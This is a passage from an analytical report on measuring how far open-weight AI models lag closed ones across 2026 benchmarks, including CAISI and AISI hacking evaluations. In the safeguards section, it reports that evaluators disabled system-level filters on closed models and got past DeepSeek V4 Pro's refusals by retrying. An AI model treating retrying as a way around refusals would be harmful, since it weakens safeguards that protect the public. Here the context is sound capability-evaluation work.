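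Other tests show less benefit from a bigger budget. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 solved 42 of the 49 tasks in one group with two hours for each, and 47 with 16 hours. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found almost no gain from a larger budget for DeepSeek V4 Pro on Cybench, but the researchers had capped that run at a low limit, so the result doesn't rule out gains from a higher one.

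Setting the budget in dollars instead of tokens would also favour the cheaper open models, as long as they could make good use of longer runs. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For $85, DeepSeek V4 Pro could have used about seven billion tokens.

### Reasoning settings and repeated attempts

Many models let users choose how much the model reasons before answering. In its May evaluation, CAISI ran GPT-5.5 on "xhigh" and both Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on "max". Each developer defines its own settings, so these may not represent equal amounts of reasoning. Testing the leader on a middle setting and the follower on its highest would understate the lag.

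Allowing several attempts tends to narrow the score gap when the leader already succeeds often. If one model solves a task 10% of the time and another solves it 60% of the time, their chances of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts are 65% and nearly 100%, so the gap falls from 50 points to 35.

Whether Kimi K3 matched the best closed models on the same 32-step network depends on how a match is defined. UK AISI and CAISI report that it completed the network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. If a single success is enough, Kimi K3 had matched them. But it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, so by that measure it was still well behind.

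### Hosting and numerical precision

Mistakes by outside hosts make only open models look worse. Epoch AI tested several open models through different hosts and found that the host affected every model's score. Some hosts cut answers short or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. In one case, the reasoning setting never reached the host, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three levels.

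Hosts also did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with established models such as Qwen3. Testers usually want to publish soon after a release, when these faults are most common. The first lag they report for a new open model may therefore be too long, and a later test could show that the model had matched the leader from the start.

Moonshot investigated odd scores that users had reported since the release of Kimi K2 Thinking. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of them to wrong settings for how the model picks each word, and describes widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and other hosts. Moonshot has an interest in blaming the hosts, but independent experiments also show large differences. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) found that a small DeepSeek model scored 78.5% with the reference software and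 61.9% with Ollama, another program for running models. They traced such differences partly to hidden changes in the prompt or in how the software generates text.

Hosts can also store a model's weights at lower numerical precision, which saves memory but may reduce accuracy. The *compar:IA* team warns that some hosts do this without disclosing it. The resulting losses can be hard to measure because scores also vary between runs at the same precision. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) therefore compares the effect of lower precision with that variation.

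CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, using an 8-bit version instead of the 16-bit original because Z.ai seemed to serve the 8-bit version to its customers. To rule out a serious loss of accuracy, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest. Those checks would catch many problems, but neither involves long tasks with tools, where small errors can build up.

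AISI used outside hosts and made no special effort to get the best performance out of open models. It judges that its set-up probably underestimates them slightly, so the true lag on its tests may be a little shorter than it reported.

### Safeguards and refusals

A model that refuses a hacking task fails it, even if it could have done the work. Closed developers can add filters around a model to block dangerous requests, while anyone running an open-weight model can leave such filters out. Refusals therefore tend to lower the leader's scores more and make the measured lag shorter than the real one.

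To prevent this, CAISI switched off these system-level safeguards when it tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but it left in place the refusals that developers had trained into the models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's requests, and AISI got past the refusals by trying again.

Researchers without such access have to test the public versions. Their results are still useful for judging when an open model offers an attacker more help than the closed models available to the public. But that can happen long before the open model matches the closed ones in ability.

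### Who produced the scores

Few analysts run every model themselves, so a series of lags often combines scores from testers who used different conditions. The researchers behind the 17-benchmark comparison of open and closed models audited where their scores came from, with Claude Opus 4.7 doing most of the work:

| Source of the scores | Public benchmarks | Private benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One independent tester, comparable conditions | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR's time horizons |
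| One tester, with some reservation | None | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, FictionLiveBench |
| Mixed sources or conditions | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, Terminal-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam | None |

About 70% of the GSM8K scores came from technical reports by the models' own developers, who gave their models different numbers of worked examples. Aider Polyglot and Terminal-Bench, which test programming and command-line work, accept results from outside contributors, whose settings or scaffolds vary.

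Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond with its own results for leading models from 2023 to 2025 and found no significant differences. For the seven models with a developer-reported score, that score was 1.1 points higher on average, and the gap was about the same for open and closed models. But GPQA Diamond is simple to run, and developers have many more choices in how they run tests of agents.

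*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. Suppose an open model scores 43% with the standard scaffold and 50% with its developer's own software. It trails Opus 4.5 in both kinds of test. But a table that takes the open model's score from its developer and Opus 4.5's from an independent tester would show 50% against 45.9%, and wrongly suggest that the open model had caught up.

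Mixing sources can also hide a real match. If another open model scores 47% with the standard scaffold, it has matched Opus 4.5 under equal conditions. But a table that lists Opus 4.5 at 55.4% would show the open model more than eight points behind, and the measured lag would keep growing.

Even one tester's results can mix test conditions. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for *SWE-bench Verified*, and models' scores rose significantly. A follower tested after the upgrade could have matched a leader tested before it without being as good. Epoch AI therefore reran key models, and its default chart shows only results from the new version. The scores on that chart are comparable, but it omits any former leader that Epoch AI did not rerun, which can make the measured lag too short.

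## Why the same developers get different lags on different benchmarks

Two models that run under identical conditions can be two months apart on one benchmark and eight months apart on another. Estimates of the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, covered that range within about three months of its release. The tests measure different skills, some of their tasks take far longer than others, some of their questions are secret, and analysts use different rules for what counts as a match. A few pairs of estimates differ mainly in one of these respects, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much each one matters.

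### Fourteen estimates for three models

The table lists estimated lags for three Chinese open-weight models, counted from each model's release unless otherwise noted. Where a tester named a matching closed model but gave no lag, the figure is the time between the two models' release dates.

| Follower | Tests | Closed model at the same level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own choice, according to CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 |
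| | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| | Short hacking tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| | Simulated networks, AISI | None named, but below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 |
| | Five domains combined, CAISI | GPT-5 | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
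| | Short hacking tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 |
| | Hacking benchmarks, CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| | All domains combined, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| | Simulated networks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, scaling01 | Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, Raschka | A model from late April | 3.1, from the publication of the weights |
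| | ECI, scaling01's own estimate | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| | FrontierMath, scaling01 | None named, but below GPT-5.2 Pro | more than 7 |

The Intelligence Index gives a short lag for all three models. The longest lags come from simulated networks, CAISI's combined scale and very hard mathematics. The pattern is similar for all three developers, so lucky timing of one release probably doesn't explain it.

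The choice of test also changes which developer looks closest to the frontier. DeepSeek V4 Pro has a shorter lag than GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index, but a longer one on AISI's and CAISI's tests. GLM-5.2 scored higher on the index, but it came out more than seven weeks after DeepSeek V4 Pro. The closed model it matched there, GPT-5.4, was only about two weeks newer than Sonnet 4.6, the model DeepSeek V4 Pro matched, so GLM-5.2's lag was longer. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model more than two months newer than DeepSeek V4 Pro's match, so its lag was slightly shorter.

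### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, with the same agent software and token budgets for every model. It hosted the model on its own servers, used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond to check that nothing had gone wrong. The scores, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
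|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
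| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 94 | 99 |

"Semi-private" means that a few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions. For DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking score, CAISI ran the model on only some of the tasks and used its own statistical scale to estimate the model's results on the rest.

DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6, a model less than three months older, on four of the nine tests, and was one point behind on GPQA Diamond. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, so the long lag must come mainly from those three. The table has no scores for GPT-5, which CAISI considers equal to DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI based that match on the combined scale, which it fitted to 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

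DeepSeek's technical report, by contrast, showed its model about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, on benchmarks DeepSeek had selected. The report did not include the three tests on which CAISI found the model furthest behind.

CAISI committed to its whole suite in advance, so it did not pick the nine tests for their results. But its chart comparing the two sets of benchmarks exaggerates the contrast with DeepSeek's selection, because it includes only the CAISI tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged. The eight-month figure does not have this problem because it uses the whole suite.

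### Objections to the eight-month figure

Critics of the figure can point out that nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench. It might contain faulty tasks, or favour American models for reasons that have little to do with programming skill. Serious errors can go unnoticed in private tests, as they did in the first version of FrontierMath.

They can also point out that CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which administers the export controls on AI chips. A long Chinese lag would suggest that the controls work, so the department has an interest in that result.

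CAISI's main defence is that it committed to its tests in advance, and its published results are consistent with that. It reported all four tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6. It also called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. An agency that wanted only to make the model look bad could have left these findings out. But the commitment is only a partial defence, because CAISI also chose the tests and had developed five of the nine itself.

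Outsiders can check much of the work because seven of the nine benchmarks are public and anyone can download DeepSeek V4 Pro. The large differences are not confined to secret questions. On CTF-Archive, which is public, GPT-5.5's odds of success were about five times DeepSeek V4 Pro's, compared with about 4.5 times on PortBench and 4.4 times on ARC-AGI-2.

Testers outside the US government have found long lags too. AISI, a British institute, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on simulated networks than a closed model from seven months earlier. The independent study *How far behind are open models?* puts open models eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks. But AISI found a shorter lag, five months, on short tasks.

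DeepSeek's two-month figure is weaker evidence about general ability than CAISI's eight-month figure, because DeepSeek chose its own tests and has at least as strong an interest in the result as CAISI. Eight months could still be too long, since ARC-AGI-2 was one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's worst tests and may have accounted for a fifth of the weight in CAISI's scale.

### Short tasks and long ones

AISI's results are the best evidence on how task length affects the lag, because AISI tested the same models on both short and long hacking tasks. Each of the 70 short tasks tests a particular hacking skill. They span four levels of difficulty, and every model got five attempts at each task. The long tasks are simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long series of dependent steps. One network has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

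Both open models were further behind on the long exercises. GLM-5.2's lag rose from about four months to just under seven, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from five to more than seven.

GLM-5.2's two lags differ by about two and a half months, which is the time between Anthropic's releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only the previous version, Opus 4.5, on the networks. If Anthropic had released the same Opus 4.6 a month earlier, the difference between the two lags would have been a month smaller.

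Task length seems to matter more here than difficulty. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, so the harder short tasks did not show a longer lag. This is a weak check, though, because only eight of the 70 tasks were at the top level.

One possible reason is that long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a closed model gets each step right 97% of the time and an open model 94% of the time. On single steps they are three points apart, which a test with 70 tasks could easily miss. The chances of completing 32 steps in a row are:

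0.97³² ≈ 38% and 0.94³² ≈ 14%

This widens the score gap without lengthening a strict lag, because an older closed model that also got 94% of steps right would match the open model on both tests. But if the short test is too noisy to separate 97% from 94%, the open model will seem to have matched the newer closed model on the short test but not on the long one.

The other possibility is that open models are separately weak at skills that long tasks need, such as keeping to a plan or recovering from mistakes. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because they could not sustain a long plan. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. It ran each model ten times on the one network for which it published results.

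The scoring also differs. AISI scores the short tasks by the number of successes and the network by the average number of steps completed. The network's higher token limit probably doesn't explain the different lags, since raising the limit on the short tasks didn't change the matches there.

### One subject and several

CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 allows a similar comparison between subjects. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on hacking tests alone, but matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, when all the domains were combined. Both results used the same tester and statistical method, so the two-month difference probably comes mostly from the subjects. The combined scale includes hacking, which suggests that GLM-5.2 was more than six months behind in some of the other domains.

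AISI and CAISI both found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on hacking, although AISI used outside hosts and a different set of tasks. This is good evidence that changing the tester need not alter the lag much when the tasks are similar in subject and length.

Programming shows how much can depend on the particular test. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. Opus 4.8 was less than three weeks old at the time. CAISI's scores put GLM-5.2 below even Opus 4.6, which would make the lag more than four months:

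| Programming test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75 | 79 |
| PortBench (private) | 42 | 60 |

The four-point difference on the public test is small enough to be noise. The 18-point difference on PortBench is about three times its standard error.

### Causes that the estimates cannot separate

Almost everything differed between the two-month and eight-month estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag, so the difference can't be attributed to secret questions alone. DeepSeek and CAISI each chose their own tests. CAISI's included abstract reasoning and hacking, and two of them used questions that were not public.

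CAISI's results on two programming tests, one public and one private, cannot show that the lag is longer on the private test, although sharing a tester and a broad subject seems to make the comparison cleaner. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by five points on the public test and 16 on the private one, but on both it scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model. A strict lag depends on the order of the models, which was the same on both tests, and not on the size of the score gap. Showing a longer lag would require scores on both tests for older leaders, such as GPT-5.

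PortBench's questions are secret, but it also tests a different kind of work from SWE-bench Verified, and developers have had less opportunity to train for it. CTF-Archive is public, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on it too. The lag may therefore depend on whether developers routinely aim for a test rather than on whether its questions are secret.

The 17-benchmark comparison has the same problem on a larger scale, because its public and private groups shared no benchmarks. To isolate the effect of secrecy, testers would need to write private questions that match a public benchmark as closely as GSM1k matched GSM8K, and run several years of models from both sides on them.

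### The same scores under different rules

The effect of the matching rule is easier to isolate, because an analyst can apply several rules to the same scores. scaling01 did this for Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where the model scored between Claude Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and Claude Fable 5, then 37 days old. The lag is 1.6 months if counted from the release of Opus 4.8 and 1.2 months if counted from that of Fable 5. Measuring the distance between the American and Chinese trend lines instead gives 2.9 months.

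The way a company combines its tests also matters. On the Progress Index, another Artificial Analysis index, Raschka counted 95 days for Kimi K3. If Moonshot released the weights on 27 July as planned, the count starts on 23 April, the day GPT-5.5 Pro came out. Moonshot opened its service 11 days before the planned weight release, and leaving out those days reduces the count to 84. That is still more than twice the 37 days counted from Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, even though both counts start with the first closed model that had an equal or higher score.

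Two scales can also disagree about which model is better. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, Sonnet 4.6 is the first closed model to reach DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the Intelligence Index. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 twelve days earlier, so unless the chart's data omit it, Opus 4.6 must have scored lower than DeepSeek V4 Pro on that index. CAISI rated Opus 4.6 above DeepSeek V4 Pro by 199 points. No choice of tolerance or trend line would reconcile these opposite rankings.

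### Results by field

Kimi K3 was at the frontier in some fields and far behind in others. According to scaling01, it led WebDev Arena, where models build web pages, and shared the lead with Fable 5 on KernelBench, a test of writing efficient code for AI chips. On FrontierMath, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which had come out seven months earlier.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath result is preliminary. It also compares Kimi K3 with an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's access to most of the benchmark's problems could have made the lag look too long.

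These differences make it easy for a developer to choose benchmarks that favor its model. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19, and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested hacking, long documents or advanced mathematics. scaling01 concluded that Kimi K3 was comparable to the leading American models at coding, but that the results could not support a claim about its overall ability.

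The Intelligence Index has a milder version of this bias. By scaling01's count, tests of agents and short coding problems make up 58% of its weight, so scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability. The short lag on this index may be the relevant one for a company that wants a coding assistant.

Epoch AI has published lags for individual fields that are longer than its overall figure. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives that four-month figure as the overall average for early 2026. For hacking, Barry found in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

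Part of that hacking lag may be time that passed after GLM-5.3's release. Mantell and Stewart describe the lag as the distance between today's best open model and closed models from six to seven months ago, which suggests that they counted to October rather than to the release date. CAISI had already published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, so the lag at release would have been at least a month shorter.

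Anthropic's researchers reached a compatible result using a looser standard, which requires two models to share an ability but not to have equal scores. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos Preview, can do advanced hacking work without human help. Mythos Preview came out on 7 April, a little over six months before Barry's analysis. Anthropic has a possible conflict of interest because it competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3.

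Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a furniture-assembly test, which uses 60 photographs of three pieces of IKEA furniture under construction to measure visual and spatial reasoning. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, or about five points a month. At that pace, a seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 36 points. If each photograph counted as one question, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about nine points, or less than two months of progress. Although the test is small, progress was so fast that noise alone could hardly explain the whole lag.

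Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than overall, while CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The two comparisons involve different models and dates. Epoch AI's overall figure is also based on a lenient rule for what counts as a match, and a strict rule would make the overall lag six months. So it is too early to say whether hacking is a particular strength or weakness of open models.

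### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking ability together in July 2026. They give no lag in months, but their scores put some limits on it. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not achieve the test's most serious outcome in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models achieved it in 20 on average.

CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57% on the same benchmark earlier that month. Kimi K3 had therefore not matched a 100-day-old closed model, so it lagged by at least 3.3 months on this test. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's earlier assessment, which suggests that the testing conditions had changed a little, but far too little to close a 25-point gap.

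The 32-step network sets an upper limit on Kimi K3's lag. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. AISI had found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025, on this network, so Kimi K3 had passed Opus 4.5 and its lag there was under eight months. The true hacking lag could be anywhere between these limits, or differ between the two tests. For exploit writing, the ExploitBench result rules out a lag as short as Kimi K3's on the Intelligence Index, which was less than two months.

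### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. By Raschka's count, on 3 December the model was 93 days behind on the Progress Index. It scored 337, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. So the two best open-weight models, one Chinese and one American, were about three months apart.

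The Intelligence Index was more favourable to Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives its score as 55, two points more than Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were tied. Only Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, scored higher, at 58, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was less than two months behind when the service opened.

The two indices again rank the models differently, since Fable 5.1 had at least equalled Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index. They also differ from the ECI on the leading models. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top ECI score in October, according to Mantell and Stewart, but were five points apart on the Intelligence Index.

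In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT Home, reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and that Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. With a tolerance of one point, this result would count as a match and there would be no lag.

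The same article reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro placed much lower on Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions with AI agents. The ranking uses signs of success or failure in each session, such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands. After more than 17,500 sessions, the model was first among open-weight models but 13th overall. Some of the places above it may belong to different settings of the same model, so the rank can't be converted into a lag in months. But the result suggests that a model can come second on an index of fixed tests and still be some way behind in everyday use.

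China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A long lag on hacking tests would partly reflect that decision, so those tests would be a poor guide to how far Moonshot trails in general. The decision matters less for open-weight models as a class, because anyone can still download GLM-5.3.

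## Why some series show the lag growing and others shrinking

In May 2026, *How far behind are open models?* reported that open models had been falling further behind closed ones since January 2025. In July, AISI reported that open models were catching up in hacking. Other series disagree in the same way:

| Series | What it covers | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability (ECI) | 3 months, January 2023 to October 2025 | 4 months, January to May 2026 |
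| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | Lowest around January 2025 | 4–6 months (public tests) and 8–10 (private), May 2026 |
| AISI | Hacking | 6–10 months, models from January to September 2025 | 4–7 months, models from April and June 2026 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 9.8 months, December 2024 | 2.2–3.4 months, April to June 2026 |
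| Dborin | Average of 18 Artificial Analysis tests | Just under 5 months | Just under 5 months |

All five series compare open models with closed ones. CAISI instead compares the United States with China. It puts the American lead at roughly eight months but gives no rate of change. The trend lines from scaling01 show China's lag growing.

### Epoch AI's rise from three months to four

Epoch AI's two figures are weak evidence that the lag is growing. In the method notes for its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI put the lag at 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its later figure of four months is well within that interval.

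The researchers also changed how they averaged the lag. In October, they measured it at every ECI score both sides had reached and averaged over the scores. In May, they averaged over days. A long wait for a small improvement gets little weight in an average over scores but a lot in an average over days.

Epoch AI's September 2026 table allows a fairer comparison, because it has scores for the whole period from one version of the index. Applying the daily procedure to that table gives these averages:

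| Period | Score gap | Lag with no tolerance | Lag with a one-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6.2 points | 8.7 months | 6.6 months |
| 2025 | 5.4 points | 4.9 months | 4.1 months |
| January to August 2026 | 8.7 points | 6.5 months | 6.3 months |

In these figures, Kimi K3's release date is 16 July, when Moonshot opened the service. Using the planned release date of its weights, 11 days later, would add less than a week to the 2026 lags.

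The lag of open models shrank from 2024 to 2025 and then grew, so whether an analyst finds them catching up or falling behind depends on which two rows are compared. Between 2024 and 2026, the strict lag fell by about two months, but the lag with a one-point tolerance hardly changed.

Whether the lag grew between Epoch AI's two periods also depends on the rule. With 2023 excluded, the strict lag averaged 6.8 months up to the end of October 2025 and 6.7 months from January to May 2026. With a one-point tolerance, the average lag rose from 5.3 to 6.4 months.

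### Two DeepSeek models, 25 days apart

The decline in Bulatov's chart starts with DeepSeek-V3, which was released on 26 December 2024 and has the longest lag on the chart. The growth in *How far behind are open models?* starts around the release of DeepSeek's R1 on 20 January 2025, when the lag was at its shortest. Measured from these starting points, the lag could only shrink in the first case and grow in the second.

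DeepSeek-V3's lag also depends heavily on the scale. Bulatov's chart matches it with Claude 3 Opus, which was 9.8 months older. SemiAnalysis considers it a match for GPT-4o, which was seven and a half months older, on a composite where the two models scored 94.1 and 95.5. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3 was only 3.4 months behind by the strict rule.

Counting back from the same two releases even gives opposite trends on two scales:

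| Model | Lag on the Intelligence Index | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 9.8 months | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months | 6.9 months |

Bulatov applied one version of the Intelligence Index to every model, which avoids mixing old and new scores. But that version uses hard, recent tests, so models from 2023 score near the bottom and their order is unreliable. Bulatov removed one model, Solar Mini, because the index ranked it above open models that were clearly stronger at the time.

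*how far do open weights trail the frontier* drew a similar chart with ECI scores, and it did not show the steep fall at the end. Its author suspected that the original chart lacked a logistic conversion of the scores. Converting the index totals could not have changed a strict lag, because the models would have stayed in the same order. Converting each test's scores before averaging them could have changed that order, as could the ECI's different choice of tests.

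### How faster progress shortens a lag

A follower's lag is roughly the score gap divided by the leader's rate of progress, so the lag can shrink even if the gap stays the same. At Epoch AI's rates of 6 ECI points a year before reasoning models and 14 afterwards, a constant gap of 7 points is a lag of 14 months in the first period and 6 months in the second.

The lag does not change at once, because the follower is still at a level the leader reached during the slow period. Suppose both sides speed up on the same day, from r₁ to r₂ points a month, and the gap stays at G points. After t months, the lag is:

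lag(t) = G/r₁ − t × (r₂/r₁ − 1)

This holds until the follower reaches the score the leader had on the day progress sped up, which takes G/r₂ months. With Epoch AI's rates, the lag starts at 14 months and falls by one and a third months every month for six months, then stays at six months. An analyst who extended the trend from those first six months would predict that the follower would catch up four and a half months later, even though it was still 7 points behind and not closing the gap.

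If the follower instead repeats the leader's progress exactly six months later, the lag stays at six months while the score gap grows from 3 points to 7. A widening score gap therefore does not show that the follower is taking longer to match the leader.

The ECI averages show a similar effect. Open models were 8.7 points behind in 2026, compared with 6.2 in 2024, but their lag in time had not grown because each point represented less time.

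The size of the acceleration is uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year around April 2024, which would cut the lag for a 7-point gap from about ten months to just over five. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, which would shrink the lag for a constant score gap by anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds.

Acceleration also helps explain why the lag was so short in January 2025. Closed models had gained 12.7 ECI points in the seven months before R1 came out. Any open model scoring within that range could be at most seven months behind, because no closed model had reached those scores earlier.

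This effect is temporary. Epoch AI found steady progress on the ECI after September 2024, so the general acceleration can't explain a lag that was still shrinking in 2026. Progress in hacking ability could have accelerated separately. AISI saw rapid progress at the frontier up to February 2026, but it hasn't published the score gaps. Without them, we can't tell whether open models got closer to the leader's score or the leader just took less time to gain each point.

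### Coding, hacking and everything else

Dborin found that the lag on Artificial Analysis's coding index fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other tests rose moderately. The average across all 18 measures stayed flat because these changes offset each other. If coding was the only measure to improve, its fall of about 13 months would have lowered the average by 0.7 months, and a rise of less than a month on each of the others would have cancelled that out.

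Dborin's company, Doubleword, is an AI vendor, and the article is informal. Still, its result could help reconcile the other series, because the Intelligence Index gives a lot of weight to coding and agentic tasks. Open models could be catching up quickly on that index while falling behind on tests of mathematics or abstract reasoning.

AISI's evidence that the lag in hacking has shrunk is stronger for short tasks than for long ones. To compare its results with earlier ones, AISI used 70 of its current 96 short tasks. The lags on those tasks were four and five months, clearly shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured in 2025. On the long tasks, which use simulated networks, the lags were around seven months or more, which is not clearly shorter than the 2025 range.

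The new range also comes from only two open models, and the closed models they matched came out before a large jump in hacking ability. AISI saw that jump in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and warned that its result does not predict whether open models will make the same jump. If open models take longer to match those two than they took to match earlier closed models, the lag will grow again.

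Barry's October 2026 estimate of six to seven months is longer than AISI's figure for short tasks, but this doesn't show that the lag has started to grow, because Barry used Epoch AI's hacking index, which combines different tests.

### Trends that depend on a few releases

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons to estimate that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, also finds that open models' horizons double every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5 months. At those rates, the lag would shrink by 0.4 months every month and disappear in less than 11 months.

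METR's estimates up to November 2025, which Epoch AI lists, show how fragile such a forecast is. The doubling times below come from the first and last record-setting models in each period. The last models are Kimi K2 Thinking for the open side and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for the closed side:

| Start of the period | Open models double every | Closed models double every |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 3.7 months | 5.5 months |
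| December 2024 | 6.7 months | 5.4 months |

Open models improved faster than closed ones if the period starts in June 2024, but more slowly if it starts in December. Most of their gain came in the second half of 2024, when the best open model's horizon rose from about 2 minutes to 18. Ending the closed series with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had a much longer horizon, would also cut the closed models' doubling time to 4.3 or 3.9 months.

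The team behind *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* likewise warned that it was extrapolating from very little data.

The most recent series is Raschka's, from December 2026. On the Progress Index, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. These three releases suggest no clear trend.

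They also fit poorly with Dborin's line for the Intelligence Index, which reached a lag of zero on 3 December 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 had already beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on that index in September, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was at least two months behind on 3 December.

### Measuring a change in the lag

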